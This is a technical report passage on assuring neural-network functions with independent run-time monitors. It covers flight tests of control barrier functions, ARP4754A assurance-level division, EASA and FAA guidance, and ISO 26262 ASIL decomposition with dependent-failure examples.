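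Auto GCAS also depends on working navigation. The Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes an F-16 lost in South Korea in December 2023. The aircraft's combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather, and the pilot lost the main flight and navigation instruments. The investigators' finding concerns the instruments, not Auto GCAS, but Auto GCAS relies on the same kind of data. A single fault could therefore cause a common-cause failure, disorienting the pilot and disabling the monitor together.

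### Several hazards at once

Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent than collisions with the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's companion system, Auto ACAS, chooses among nine escape manoeuvres instead of one. During training, F-16s carry pods that exchange data, and their computers use it to coordinate their escape manoeuvres. The system doesn't have to recognise other aircraft by camera or radar, but it works only if they carry pods too. A civilian Cessna that collided with an F-16, killing the two people aboard the Cessna, would not have had one. The two systems can also conflict, since pulling up from the ground may put an F-16 in another aircraft's path.

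NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, the design behind the first edition of F3269, extends the idea to many hazards. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, obstacles and airspace boundaries. Each monitor outputs a requested manoeuvre and a rating of how serious the consequence of inaction would be. The "moral compass" rules then give priority to the manoeuvre that would avert the most serious consequence. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one complex monitor, partly because simple monitors are easier to verify.

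Hook and Skoog also split the recovery function. A monitor issues a manoeuvre request, and a separate component translates it into commands for an existing autopilot, so the designers need not build a new one. An "integrity manager" replaces F3269's input manager and also checks the system's own health. A second switch handles deteriorating data so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency. The planned test aircraft was the HQ-90, a drone with a wingspan of nearly 15 feet and a maximum take-off weight of 115 pounds, with a human safety pilot connected by radio. Their slides describe the design but give no flight results for it, so they offer little evidence on how well the priority rules work when hazards coincide.

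### Control barrier functions on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the Air Force modified to test experimental flight controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests on this aircraft of Guardrails, a system that uses control barrier functions to limit what the pilot can make the aircraft do. An AI pilot can fly the X-62A, but a human flew every test in the paper.

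A control barrier function h(x) gives each state x of the aircraft a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A command is acceptable if h falls no faster than α(h), a limit that shrinks to zero at the edge:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

For an altitude floor, h could be the height above the floor, with α(h) = 0.1h per second (an invented value). The aircraft could then descend at up to 100 feet per second at 1,000 feet above the floor, up to 10 feet per second at 100 feet above, and not at all at the floor. This simple version assumes the aircraft can change its rate of descent instantly. A real aircraft cannot, and finding a function that accounts for its limits is difficult.

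Guardrails avoids much of that difficulty by simulating an escape, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It sets h to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, and also requires the turn to end in a known safe condition. It then blends the pilot's command with the escape command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

Inside the safe set, the escape command has a weight of λ = e^(−βh), where β controls how sharply the command takes over. The weight is about 5% when βh is 3, 37% when βh is 1, and 100% at the edge of the set, where h is 0. Auto GCAS, by contrast, switches to its recovery all at once.

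The team flew 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

| What Guardrails limited | What happened |
|---|---|
| Load on the pilot: 0.2 to 4 g | Measured load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
| Altitude: 18,700 to 22,700 feet | The aircraft stayed inside, but moved gently up and down when the pilot pushed against a limit |
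| Geofence | The aircraft turned and flew alongside the fence while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load together | The aircraft stayed behind the fence and above the floor through repeated attempts over ten minutes; the load slightly exceeded its limits |

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although a strict reading would count the extra load as a small violation. Guardrails kept the commanded load within the limits, but the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than their model predicted. A margin inside the limit could prevent the extra load. The up-and-down movement came from repeated shifts of authority between the pilot and the escape command. Stronger blending would reduce this movement but give the pilot less control.

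The most instructive problem was a rapid loss of speed in some tests, which Guardrails did not limit. The team suggests adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow. The model left out changes in airspeed because Guardrails did not control them. It also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. A mathematical guarantee covers only the hazards that the designers included, and it holds only as far as the model matches the aircraft.

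These flights are good evidence that a filter can hold a fast aircraft at a known boundary even when a human pilot is determined to cross it. They are weaker evidence for a learned pilot, which could issue commands in faster or stranger sequences than a human would try. With only 14 test points, they also provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Hazards outside the monitor

Before such flights took place, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examined what could go wrong in a hypothetical test of a learned pilot. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation behind a human-flown leader. A filter based on control barrier functions would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence. A separate envelope monitor would switch off the experiment if the aircraft exceeded limits on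 quantities such as speed, roll or load. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

The researchers examined each signal that passed between people, computers and aircraft, and asked whether it could cause harm by being present, absent, early, late, too brief or too long. They identified six hazards: insufficient separation, loss of control, leaving the permitted airspace, an overly aggressive manoeuvre, loss of test data, and failure to carry out the planned operation. The filter directly enforces only the limits on separation and airspace.

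They also collected 14 scenarios that could lead to these hazards. Most begin outside the filter, and they fall into roughly four groups:

| Source of trouble | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data | Loss of satellite positioning, communications or sensing |
| Surroundings | Icing, turbulence behind the leader, an undetected aircraft |
| People | Distraction, overload, disorientation, loss of consciousness |
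| Attack | Someone takes control of the aircraft or gains access to its data |

Loss of satellite positioning can lead to a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace, and the filter is meant to prevent both. The design calls for a filter completely independent of the network, but the filter, the network, the envelope monitor and the safety pilot all receive the same position reports for the two aircraft.

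The analysis also exposed a problem with the starting conditions. The crew may need to enter a new geofence during the flight, and could place it so close that the aircraft cannot turn in time. The usual proof holds only if the aircraft starts in a safe state, so it would not apply. The researchers therefore added a check on the new boundary before it reaches the filter.

This work leaves perception largely untested. Auto GCAS gets the location of the ground from a map, Auto ACAS gets other aircraft's positions from their pods, and Guardrails used a fence at known coordinates. The proposed formation test would use position reports from the leader. None of these systems has to recognise a hazard in a camera image, so their success cannot settle Cofer's doubt about monitors that would have to.

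Some hazards are also hard to express as a limit. Flying quickly through another aircraft's wake may be harmless, but staying in it can cause wear or loss of control. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues propose a 50-foot exclusion zone around the leader's path over the previous 60 seconds, but call this an oversimplification. They would train the network to avoid the zone but would not have the filter enforce it. The safety pilot would have to know that the filter does not protect against this hazard and decide when to intervene. An operational wingman with nobody on board would need another safeguard.

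## How aviation authorities judge independence and grant credit for a monitor

In the formation flight that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed, the neural network, the filter and the safety pilot would all rely on the same position reports. An authority approving such a design must decide whether the filter is independent of the network and, if it is, how much less evidence the network needs because of the filter. Engineers call that reduction "credit". Civil aviation developed its rules for credit for conventional systems, and they require more of the monitored function than ASTM F3269 does.

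### Dividing an assurance level

The rules come from ARP4754A, a 2010 guideline from the standards body SAE International on developing aircraft systems. The FAA roadmap treats ARP4754A and its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761, as the method for setting a component's DAL and as a starting point for learned functions.

Designers divide levels rather than probabilities because they have no accepted failure rate for software. Resistors burn out at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail, but a program gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur. As EASA explains in Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024), safety assessments therefore treat only hardware as failing at random, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep software errors rare. An assessor would not accept a claim that the inspection drone's monitor software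 fails once in ten thousand times on its own, and would ask how its makers had developed it.

Under ARP4754A, engineers start from an accident and list every combination of errors that could cause it. If an error in one component is enough, that component needs the full level. If several components must go wrong together, and are independent, the designer may divide the level in one of two ways:

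| Effect of the joint failure | Level without division | One strict member | Two middling members | Floor for any other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A | Two at B | C |
| Hazardous | B | One at B | Two at C | D |
| Major | C | One at C | Two at D | No fixed floor |

Each remaining member must meet the floor and also the level that matches the worst effect its own error could have while everything else works. For example, if a network can jerk an aircraft violently enough to badly hurt passengers before the monitor reacts, it needs the level for those injuries, even if the monitor always prevents a crash.

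A design with a learned function, a monitor and a recovery function can fail dangerously in two ways. The learned function can err while the monitor misses the error, or it can err while the recovery function fails. Each case involves two functions, and either one must be developed to level A or both to level B. If the learned function is developed to level C, the monitor and the recovery function must therefore both be developed to level A. Alternatively, all three can be developed to level B.

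These options come from the 2010 edition. SAE replaced it with ARP4754B in December 2023, so a new project has to confirm the exact wording in the new edition. EASA's concept paper already directs applicants to ARP4754B, and still assumes designers would lower a level unless told not to.

### Different requirements and different designs

ARP4754A calls for two kinds of independence. Functional independence means the functions have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement cannot make them all fail. For example, an aeroplane on a runway can slow down with wheel brakes or reverse thrust, and an error in specifying one has little effect on the other. Item development independence means the hardware and software differ in design, programming language, tools, processor or development team.

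A design can have either kind of independence without the other. Two teams may write entirely different programs from one faulty specification, and both programs will contain its fault. Two unrelated functions may also run on the same processor and operating system, where a single defect could stop both. The credit granted depends on which kind of independence the designer can show. Shared requirements must be developed to the full level, though the separately built items may still divide that level between them. Any shared item must also be developed to the full level.

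A neural network and a hand-written monitor can share a mistake, even though they are built differently enough to look very independent by these definitions. If a surveyor records the fence in the wrong place and both the network's route and the monitor's boundary use that survey, different code offers no protection. Similarly, if engineers set the monitor's limits from the flight recordings that trained the network, a gap in those recordings may affect both.

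### The learned function at level C

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, by Jane Fenn and colleagues from BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center, applies these rules to run-time assurance. If the monitor, switch and backup around a learned function must reach DAL A, the learned function itself must still reach at least DAL C under current practice.

Level C is a demanding minimum, since DO-178C sets 62 objectives for it, compared with 71 for level A. Those 62 include traceability, which training breaks. A maker who surrounds a network with level A protection must therefore still produce evidence for the network, and the existing software standard contains no method for producing it.

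The designer may also take credit only once. Suppose a catastrophic accident can happen only if two separate aircraft systems fail, and the designer assigns them levels A and C. The level C system contains a neural network, so its engineers add a monitor and propose to drop the network to level E. Fenn and colleagues rule this out because level C already reflects the protection that the other system provides. A second reduction would allow a function with no assurance to contribute to a catastrophic accident.

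Drawing the boundary of the learned function raises a similar problem. A network usually comes with ordinary software that prepares its inputs, for instance by rescaling camera images. If the same software feeds the monitor, a level A monitor depends on level C code. The designer must then either raise the preparation software to level A or give the monitor its own route to the raw data, which is the purpose of the input manager in F3269.

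The monitor's rules may themselves come from level C work. While developing and testing a network, engineers learn where it performs badly. If testing shows that the network misjudges distance in low sun, they might program the monitor to hand over to the backup in low sun. The code for that rule can meet every level A objective even though only level C evidence supports the finding behind it.

### An unassured function under a strict floor

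F3269 is meant for functions without accepted assurance, while ARP4754A does not allow such a function to contribute to a catastrophic failure, however good the monitor is. The two standards are compatible only where the accident would be less severe. ARP4754A's table sets no fixed minimum level for a major failure, so a function whose own errors have no safety effect while the monitor works could be assigned level E, which requires no evidence. An unassured network under an assured monitor is therefore plausible on a small drone, where the FAA suggests that lower levels may be enough. It is not plausible on an airliner unless the authority agrees to depart from ARP4754A.

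The disagreement comes from different views of what a proof about a monitor establishes. In the geofence proof, the drone stays inside the safe set whatever the network does, so evidence about the network adds nothing to the conclusion. ARP4754A's floor of level C makes sense if the proof might be wrong, for example because someone left out a hazard or modelled the brakes badly. Level C evidence then limits how often the aircraft has to depend on the proof. The unmodelled loss of speed in the Guardrails flights supports this caution. But the floor is a convention that predates learned functions, and no measurement shows that level C work makes a neural network safer by any particular amount.

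### Detecting every failure

Fenn and colleagues add two requirements for a design with level A protection. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail. They think designers can, in principle, meet the second requirement by isolating the monitor from the learned function. They doubt whether anyone can achieve complete detection, or whether a learned function can reach level C.

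Detecting every bad result is difficult whether the monitor checks the network's inputs or its outputs. An input monitor must be designed with enough knowledge of how the network turns inputs into outputs to predict a bad result, and checking that each value lies within its range is rarely enough. An output monitor avoids that problem but needs a definition of a safe output, which is hard to write without knowing what input the network received. Timing can also cause errors, because a network on fast, specialised hardware may respond to a scene that the monitor has not yet processed.

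Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss failures where the network gets a familiar-looking input wrong, and nobody can specify these failures in advance.

Schuster and colleagues (2022) proposed an automotive method for networks that detect objects by drawing a box around each one. The method enlarges every box just enough to guarantee that it contains the whole object. Their theorem uses a standard score, the area where the network's box and the true box overlap divided by the total area that the two cover, and the guarantee holds if the score is above zero. It does not cover the most dangerous case, in which the network overlooks an object entirely, such as an aircraft on the runway, because there is no box to enlarge. Fenn and colleagues therefore conclude that the method needs other protection alongside it, such as a second detection channel with different sensors.

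The condition is much easier to meet if the monitor checks for a dangerous effect rather than its cause. The drone's fence monitor does not have to recognise low sun, corrupted memory or bad training data, because these can cause a breach only by producing a command that would take the drone out of the safe set. A single test on position and speed detects such a command, whatever caused it. No such test exists for a network that judges whether the runway is clear, so meeting the condition there would effectively require a second network that never makes a mistake.

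### What an assessor examines

To establish independence, aviation engineers carry out a common-cause analysis, which ARP4761 divides into three studies. For the inspection drone they might run as follows:

| Study | What engineers look for | Example on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode analysis | Shared errors in requirements, design, manufacture or maintenance that make "independent" failures coincide | The network and the monitor both use a map with the fence in the wrong place |
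| Zonal analysis | Equipment in one part of the aircraft that can interfere with its neighbours | The network's processor overheats the monitor's circuit board beside it |
| Particular-risk analysis | Events from outside the systems, such as fire, lightning, bird strike or a burst engine | One bird strike breaks both position antennas |

The loss of United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989 shows why the physical studies matter. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems to move its flight controls. Its tail engine burst, and the fragments cut or damaged the lines of all three. Multiplying the three systems' small failure probabilities would not have accounted for a single event that disabled them all.

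For software, the assessor looks at partitioning. If the network and the monitor share a computer, their developers can test the partition by making the network overrun its time limit and checking that the monitor still runs on schedule. Separate computers make independence easier to show, but the assessor still has to trace shared power, clocks and data links.

When a designer duplicates a learned function to make it more reliable, EASA also suggests checking that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose two detectors each miss one aircraft in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same aircraft once in 10,000 times. If each misses a tenth of the aircraft that the other misses, this happens once in 1,000 times. Using different teams and code doesn't show which rate applies, so the designer has to run both detectors on the same scenes and compare their mistakes.

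A monitor can also lose its independence by relying on the network's assessment of itself. Some designs have the network estimate its own uncertainty and substitute a cautious value when the estimate is high. For example, a system could assume a slippery runway when the network is unsure how much grip there is. EASA accepts that monitoring functions may use such estimates. Fenn and colleagues warn that a network can be wrong yet report high confidence when inputs are unfamiliar or deliberately misleading. The same fault then produces the wrong answer and prevents the switch to a cautious value.

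### Separate sensors or better perception

Giving the monitor its own sensors removes an obvious shared cause of failure. Fenn and colleagues describe a version in which a separate sensing channel detects conditions known to degrade the network. For Cofer's taxiing network, trained only on morning images, a simple light sensor and a clock might have been enough, without having to locate the taxiway.

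In *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (2020), Susmit Jha, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar argued against separate sensing because the primary system will have better and better-funded perception than any monitor. A monitor with cheap sensors could then override a correct network, or miss a hazard that the network had detected. They proposed checking actions against a detailed model of the surroundings built from the primary system's own sensors, and concentrating on keeping that model accurate. Their system uses the model to predict the next sensor readings. A small difference between the predicted and actual readings suggests that the model is right, while a large one indicates a sensor fault, a misinterpretation or a real change, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

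The choice depends on whether shared causes or poor perception would defeat the monitor more often. Let s be the fraction of unsafe outputs whose cause also defeats the monitor, and m the fraction of the others that the monitor misses. The probability that the monitor fails, given an unsafe output, is then:

s + (1 − s) × m

With invented figures, three monitors compare as follows:

| Monitor | Shared causes (s) | Other misses (m) | Probability of failure |
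|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the network's camera | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Own sensor, fairly good | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 400 |
| Own sensor, poor | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 | About 1 in 50 |

The fairly good separate sensor is 20 times worse than the shared camera at catching unrelated faults, but four times safer overall. The poor separate sensor is twice as dangerous as the shared camera. Jha, Rushby and Shankar are therefore right that separation alone proves little, but they do not show that sharing is better. Checking predictions against the same camera may also miss an error that stays the same from frame to frame, such as a lens that shifts everything slightly to the left.

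Separate sensors seem the better choice for a fence, terrain or another aircraft that reports its position, because simple instruments measure those dangers well. A designer may have to share the good sensors for recognising people or debris, and use cruder separate ones to check the conditions in which the shared sensors work. Fenn and colleagues left assessing Jha's architecture for aviation to future work because it does not match the established patterns they were examining.

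### Three questions from the FAA

The FAA roadmap lists run-time assurance as a subject for research and poses three questions about it:

1. Did the designers get the evaluation model right?
2. Why is the secondary system a backup and not the primary, if it can guarantee safe performance?
3. How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

The question about the backup is the most probing because it tests whether the learned function should be on the aircraft at all. The best answer is still that the backup can be simple because it does not do the learned function's job, as with the inspection drone.

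Another answer is efficiency. Damour and colleagues (2021) designed a collision-avoidance system for drones that combines neural networks with a conventional lookup table, a stored list of the right advice for each situation. The table takes over where the networks perform poorly. In principle it could do the whole job, but the networks save considerable memory and power. Fenn and colleagues accept this as a reason for using the networks, but not as grounds for credit. The networks are solely responsible for the situations they handle, so both they and the table need the full assurance level.

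A third justification is performance. A network might fly a smoother or more economical route, with a safe but slower autopilot in reserve. This justification weakens as the backup improves, because the network then offers a smaller gain for its risk. It also weakens if the backup is often in control. Fenn and colleagues advise designers to consider how often each would operate. If the plain autopilot flies most of the time, the maker might as well remove the network and avoid the hazards of switching between the two.

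A designer can answer questions about the evaluation model by listing what it omits and showing that each omission is harmless or that something else covers it.

There is no agreed figure for how much confidence is enough. Even the long test record of Auto GCAS is, on its own, far from enough for a level A function. The rest of the evidence has to come from level A development, mathematical proof and knowledge of the aircraft. The roadmap does not specify how to combine these kinds of evidence, but proposes working with industry and research institutions to find methods.

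The FAA planned to study by the end of 2025 whether a "digital twin", a computer model running alongside the real system, could monitor AI in operation. It scheduled position papers on particular uses for early 2026 and gave no date for general advisory circulars. It thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned functions might be possible between 2027 and 2029. Meanwhile, FAA engineers agree on the criteria for each project with its applicant in an "issue paper". The FAA gives lower priority to functions that keep learning in flight, like the autopilot in F3269's appendix.

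### EASA's ceiling

ARP4754A sets a minimum assurance level for the monitored function, whereas EASA's concept paper sets the maximum for the learned one. At first, EASA will accept machine-learning components on aircraft only if none of their items needs level A or B. The highest level it permits is C for supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, and D for unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA's reasons are limited experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet its hardest objectives.

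For a catastrophic failure, the lowest level allowed for a member is C, which is also the highest EASA allows for a network trained on labelled examples. Such a network can contribute only at level C, with level A protection around it. An unsupervised network cannot contribute at all, because EASA limits it to level D. No learned function can use the alternative of two members at level B. EASA's limits also rule out a learned monitor in the level A role, so a designer who needs a network to recognise danger has no acceptable monitor.

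EASA also states that designers should not reduce the assurance level of items *within* a machine-learning component, although different components may have different levels. The natural reading is that a designer may divide the level between a network component and a separate monitor, but may not put both in one component and then lower the network's level. On a stricter reading, the network could take no credit, which would confine it to functions whose failure is major at worst. An applicant would need to settle this with EASA before choosing an architecture.

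Even with the ceiling, EASA wants performance measurements that give a conservative estimate of how often the learned component fails, including a margin for data not used in development. If a network misses one object in 1,000 in development data and the margin is two in 1,000, the safety assessment should assume three. EASA warns that such figures are averages. For a network that misses three objects in 1,000 overall, most of the misses may occur in fog, which may also blind the monitor.

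When the maker cannot provide complete evidence about a network's training or explainability, EASA allows measures outside the network to cover the remaining risk. These measures may not replace the safety assessment, including the work on independence. A maker that uses a monitor to compensate for gaps in the evidence must therefore still assess how the network and the monitor might fail together.

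Issue 2 covers only systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It excludes "advanced automation", in which a person intervenes only when alerted or takes no part. An inspection drone that flies alone under an automatic monitor is therefore excluded, even if its assurance levels are acceptable.

### Rules in draft

EASA has since turned part of this guidance into a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA has to reflect in aviation rules. It would set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Like the guidance, it covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Ryan, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply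 the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026 the agency also released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The draft is the document most relevant to learned pilots under automatic supervision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would keep watch when no person does. The post also describes a new credit that could lower a learned function's required level by one step if the function makes flying safer overall, though not for the most catastrophic failures. A designer would earn this credit for the function's safety benefit and not for including a monitor, so EASA would have to decide whether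 a designer could claim credit for both.

The FAA's roadmap and EASA's ceiling don't give makers detailed instructions for developing a network to level C. SAE and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, have been writing a joint standard for that purpose, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025, described a draft that covers only supervised learning completed before the system enters service. For aircraft, the draft stops at level C, as EASA's concept paper does. For air traffic systems, which use a different scale, it goes one level higher than EASA would initially accept.

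The standard relies on ARP4754 to divide assurance levels among components. It applies once a learned component has been given its level, and it sets more objectives for components whose failure matters more. It cannot be used for learned components above level C. It could therefore supply the missing evidence for a level C network beneath a level A monitor, but it would not make the monitor's task any easier.

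Progress on ED-324 has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still shows ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

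## ISO 26262: dividing a safety requirement between a learned function and its monitor

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a monitor can take on the full rigour of a safety requirement, leaving the learned function with only ordinary quality management. Aviation's rules are stricter, and a learned function that could contribute to a catastrophe must still reach level C, however good its monitor is. Engineers call the car industry's way of dividing a requirement ASIL decomposition, and Part 9 of the standard contains the rules for it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard in 2011 and revised it in 2018.

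### How a hazard gets its ASIL

Engineers start from a hazardous event, which combines a malfunction with a driving situation. For example, a car might fail to brake as it approaches stopped traffic on a motorway. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* gives three scales for classifying such an event: severity, from S1 to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries); exposure, from E1 to E4 (situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time); and controllability, from C1 to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm).

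A table in the standard gives the ASIL for each of the 36 combinations, and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

The motorway event could kill someone (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). If between 90% and 99% of drivers would notice and brake in time (C2), the three class numbers add up to 9 and the event is rated ASIL C. If nobody is watching the road, controllability becomes C3 and the rating rises to ASIL D, so the same software has to meet a stricter requirement.

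The ASIL applies first to a safety goal, such as "do not hit an object ahead", and every requirement that engineers derive from the goal inherits it. The ASIL depends on the function, not the hardware. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives the example of a climate system that uses the same hardware for cabin comfort, which needs only QM, and for clearing the windscreen, which needs more. Even a narrow function can have many requirements. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) works through this phase for a generic system and arrives at five safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

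### The permitted divisions

Part 9 allows a designer to replace one requirement with two redundant ones and give each a lower level, but only in these combinations:

| Original level | One part drops to QM | Both parts keep an ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| D | D(D) + QM(D) | Either B(D) + B(D) or C(D) + A(D) |
| C | C(C) + QM(C) | B(C) + A(C) |
| B | B(B) + QM(B) | A(B) + A(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) | None |

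The letter in brackets is the level of the original safety goal, and the rating before it is the level to which engineers must develop the part. QM(D) means ordinary quality management for one part of a requirement that started at ASIL D. The notation includes the D so that later engineers know the part belongs to a D-rated goal and don't reuse it elsewhere as if its requirement had been QM from the start.

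In every permitted combination, the levels of the two parts add up to the original level, counting QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. A designer can also divide a part again. For example, the table published by the modelling-software company No Magic allows C(D) to become B(D) + A(D). Aviation, by contrast, lets a designer take credit only once.

D(D) + QM(D) is the combination that matters for machine learning, because every other way of dividing a D-rated requirement leaves both parts with at least ASIL A, which a learned function cannot easily reach. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), an early and influential study, explained why. Like the aviation rules, the standard assumes a complete specification, which a training set cannot provide. Its software part also lists 75 development techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. Some make no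 sense for a neural network, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

At QM, those techniques no longer apply. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes the resulting design. Engineers analyse how the learned component and its monitor could fail together and remove the causes. They may then treat the learned component as not safety-related, but they must develop the monitor to the level the learned component would have needed, even if that is ASIL D. As with F3269, the design saves work only if the monitor is much simpler than the function it monitors.

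### What the division does not remove

Each part must be able to meet the safety goal alone. *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), a slide presentation, adds that both parts must lead to the same safe state. If a planner and a monitor avoid collisions only when both work, they are not redundant, and the designer cannot divide the ASIL between them. This condition applies to the QM part too, so a learned planner at QM(D) is still required to avoid collisions, although its makers need not use safety-grade methods to show that it does.

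When one element performs the normal function and the other monitors it, Part 9 recommends giving the monitor the higher ASIL, because the monitor is usually smaller and simpler. Assigning D(D) to the learned planner and QM(D) to a simple braking check would satisfy the decomposition arithmetic, but it would place the strictest requirements on the planner, which is less able to meet them.

Engineers who connect a QM(D) planner to a D(D) monitor must integrate and test the combination to ASIL D, the level of the original requirement. ASIL D integration testing therefore covers the planner, even though it was developed to QM.

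Dividing the requirement does not relax the targets for random hardware failures either. For ASIL D, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in a hundred million hours. FS Micro's *Article #56* gives the example of a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement, whose software needs no safety requirements but whose hardware must still meet the ASIL D targets. Suppose the planner's computer fails dangerously once in a million hours (an invented figure). A monitor that catches 99% of those failures leaves 10⁻⁸ per hour, which uses up the whole allowance. One that catches 99.9% leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour and some room for failures elsewhere.

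*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), a paper by participants in the standard's development, reports that some practitioners used decomposition in ways not fully consistent with its intent. It stresses that decomposition concerns systematic failures, which come from errors in requirements and design, and does not lower the integrity level that hardware must meet for random failures.

### Freedom from interference and independence

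Dividing the requirement this way depends on "sufficient independence" between the learned function and its monitor. Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* that if the designer cannot show this independence, both parts inherit the original level. A learned planner would then return to ASIL D, whose requirements its makers have no accepted way to meet.

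ISO 26262 distinguishes independence from a weaker property called freedom from interference. The difference lies in which failures each one excludes:

| | Cascading failure: one part's fault spreads to the other | Common-cause failure: one event disables both |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | Excluded | Still possible |
| Independence | Excluded | Excluded |

Freedom from interference is enough when parts with different levels only share a computer. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* describes the main concern in that case as a failure that spreads from a part with a low level, or none, to a part with a higher one. For example, a music player must not overwrite the braking software's memory. Engineers can prevent this with partitioning and checks on messages.

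Decomposition requires the planner and its monitor to be fully independent. Even if they run on separate computers and cannot disturb each other, they can fail at the same time if they use the same camera. A supplier's certificate of freedom from interference is therefore not enough to justify dividing the ASIL between them.

Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines failures as dependent if the probability that they occur together does not equal the product of their separate probabilities. Multiplying the separate probabilities made the inspection drone look ten thousand times safer than its network, but gave the wrong answer when both parts used one satellite receiver.

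### A learned planner under a braking monitor

In this example, a car drives itself on motorways with nobody supervising it. A learned planner uses camera images to control the steering, accelerator and brakes. A monitor in conventional code measures the distance to any object ahead and brakes hard if that distance is about to become too short to stop in. The safety goal, rated ASIL D, is to avoid hitting an object ahead. The designer proposes QM(D) for the planner and D(D) for the monitor.

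The monitor has to meet that goal alone. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 47 metres to stop: 7.5 during the delay and 39 while braking. On a wet road with half the grip, it needs about 86 metres. The monitor must therefore either measure the grip or always assume a wet road, in which case it will often brake needlessly on a dry one. It must also recognise a stationary lorry reliably from at least 86 metres away.

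Even a perfect braking monitor does not free the planner from ASIL D, because decomposition applies to one requirement at a time. A self-driving car has other safety goals (the levels here are assumptions):

| Safety goal | Can the braking monitor meet it alone? | Level left for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit an object ahead (D) | Yes, where it can see and stop in time | QM(D) |
| Do not steer out of the lane (D) | No, because it cannot steer | D |
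| Do not brake hard without cause (C) | No, because it can only add braking | C |

A component with several requirements takes the highest of their ASILs, so this planner remains at ASIL D. To bring it down to QM, the designer must add an assured check on steering and an assured limit on the planner's braking commands. Every other safety goal also needs an assured check or limit, and Becker and colleagues found five safety goals for lane centring alone.

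The analyst next does a dependent failure analysis, looking for an initiator (the event that starts the failure), a coupling (the route by which it reaches both parts), the effect on the safety goal, and a countermeasure. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added an annex with a framework for this analysis.

In the first version of the design, the monitor measures distance with the planner's camera. The initiator is low sun shining into the lens, and the coupling is the shared camera. The effect is that neither the planner nor the monitor detects a stopped lorry, and the car hits it at full speed. The two are therefore not independent, and the obvious countermeasure is to give the monitor its own radar. The analyst then has to examine the new design in the same way, because heavy snow could cover both the camera and the radar. A further countermeasure might detect a covered sensor and slow the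 car down.

Other shared causes follow the same pattern:

| Initiator | Coupling | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | One power supply | Planner and monitor both stop | Separate supply for the monitor and the brakes |
| Clock runs fast | One clock times every measurement | Both underestimate how fast the gap is closing | Separate clocks that check each other |
| Planner overruns its time limit | One processor | Monitor reacts late | Separate processor or enforced time slots |
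| Map shows a bridge where a lorry has stopped | Both use the map to dismiss unexpected echoes | Neither brakes | No map data in the monitor |
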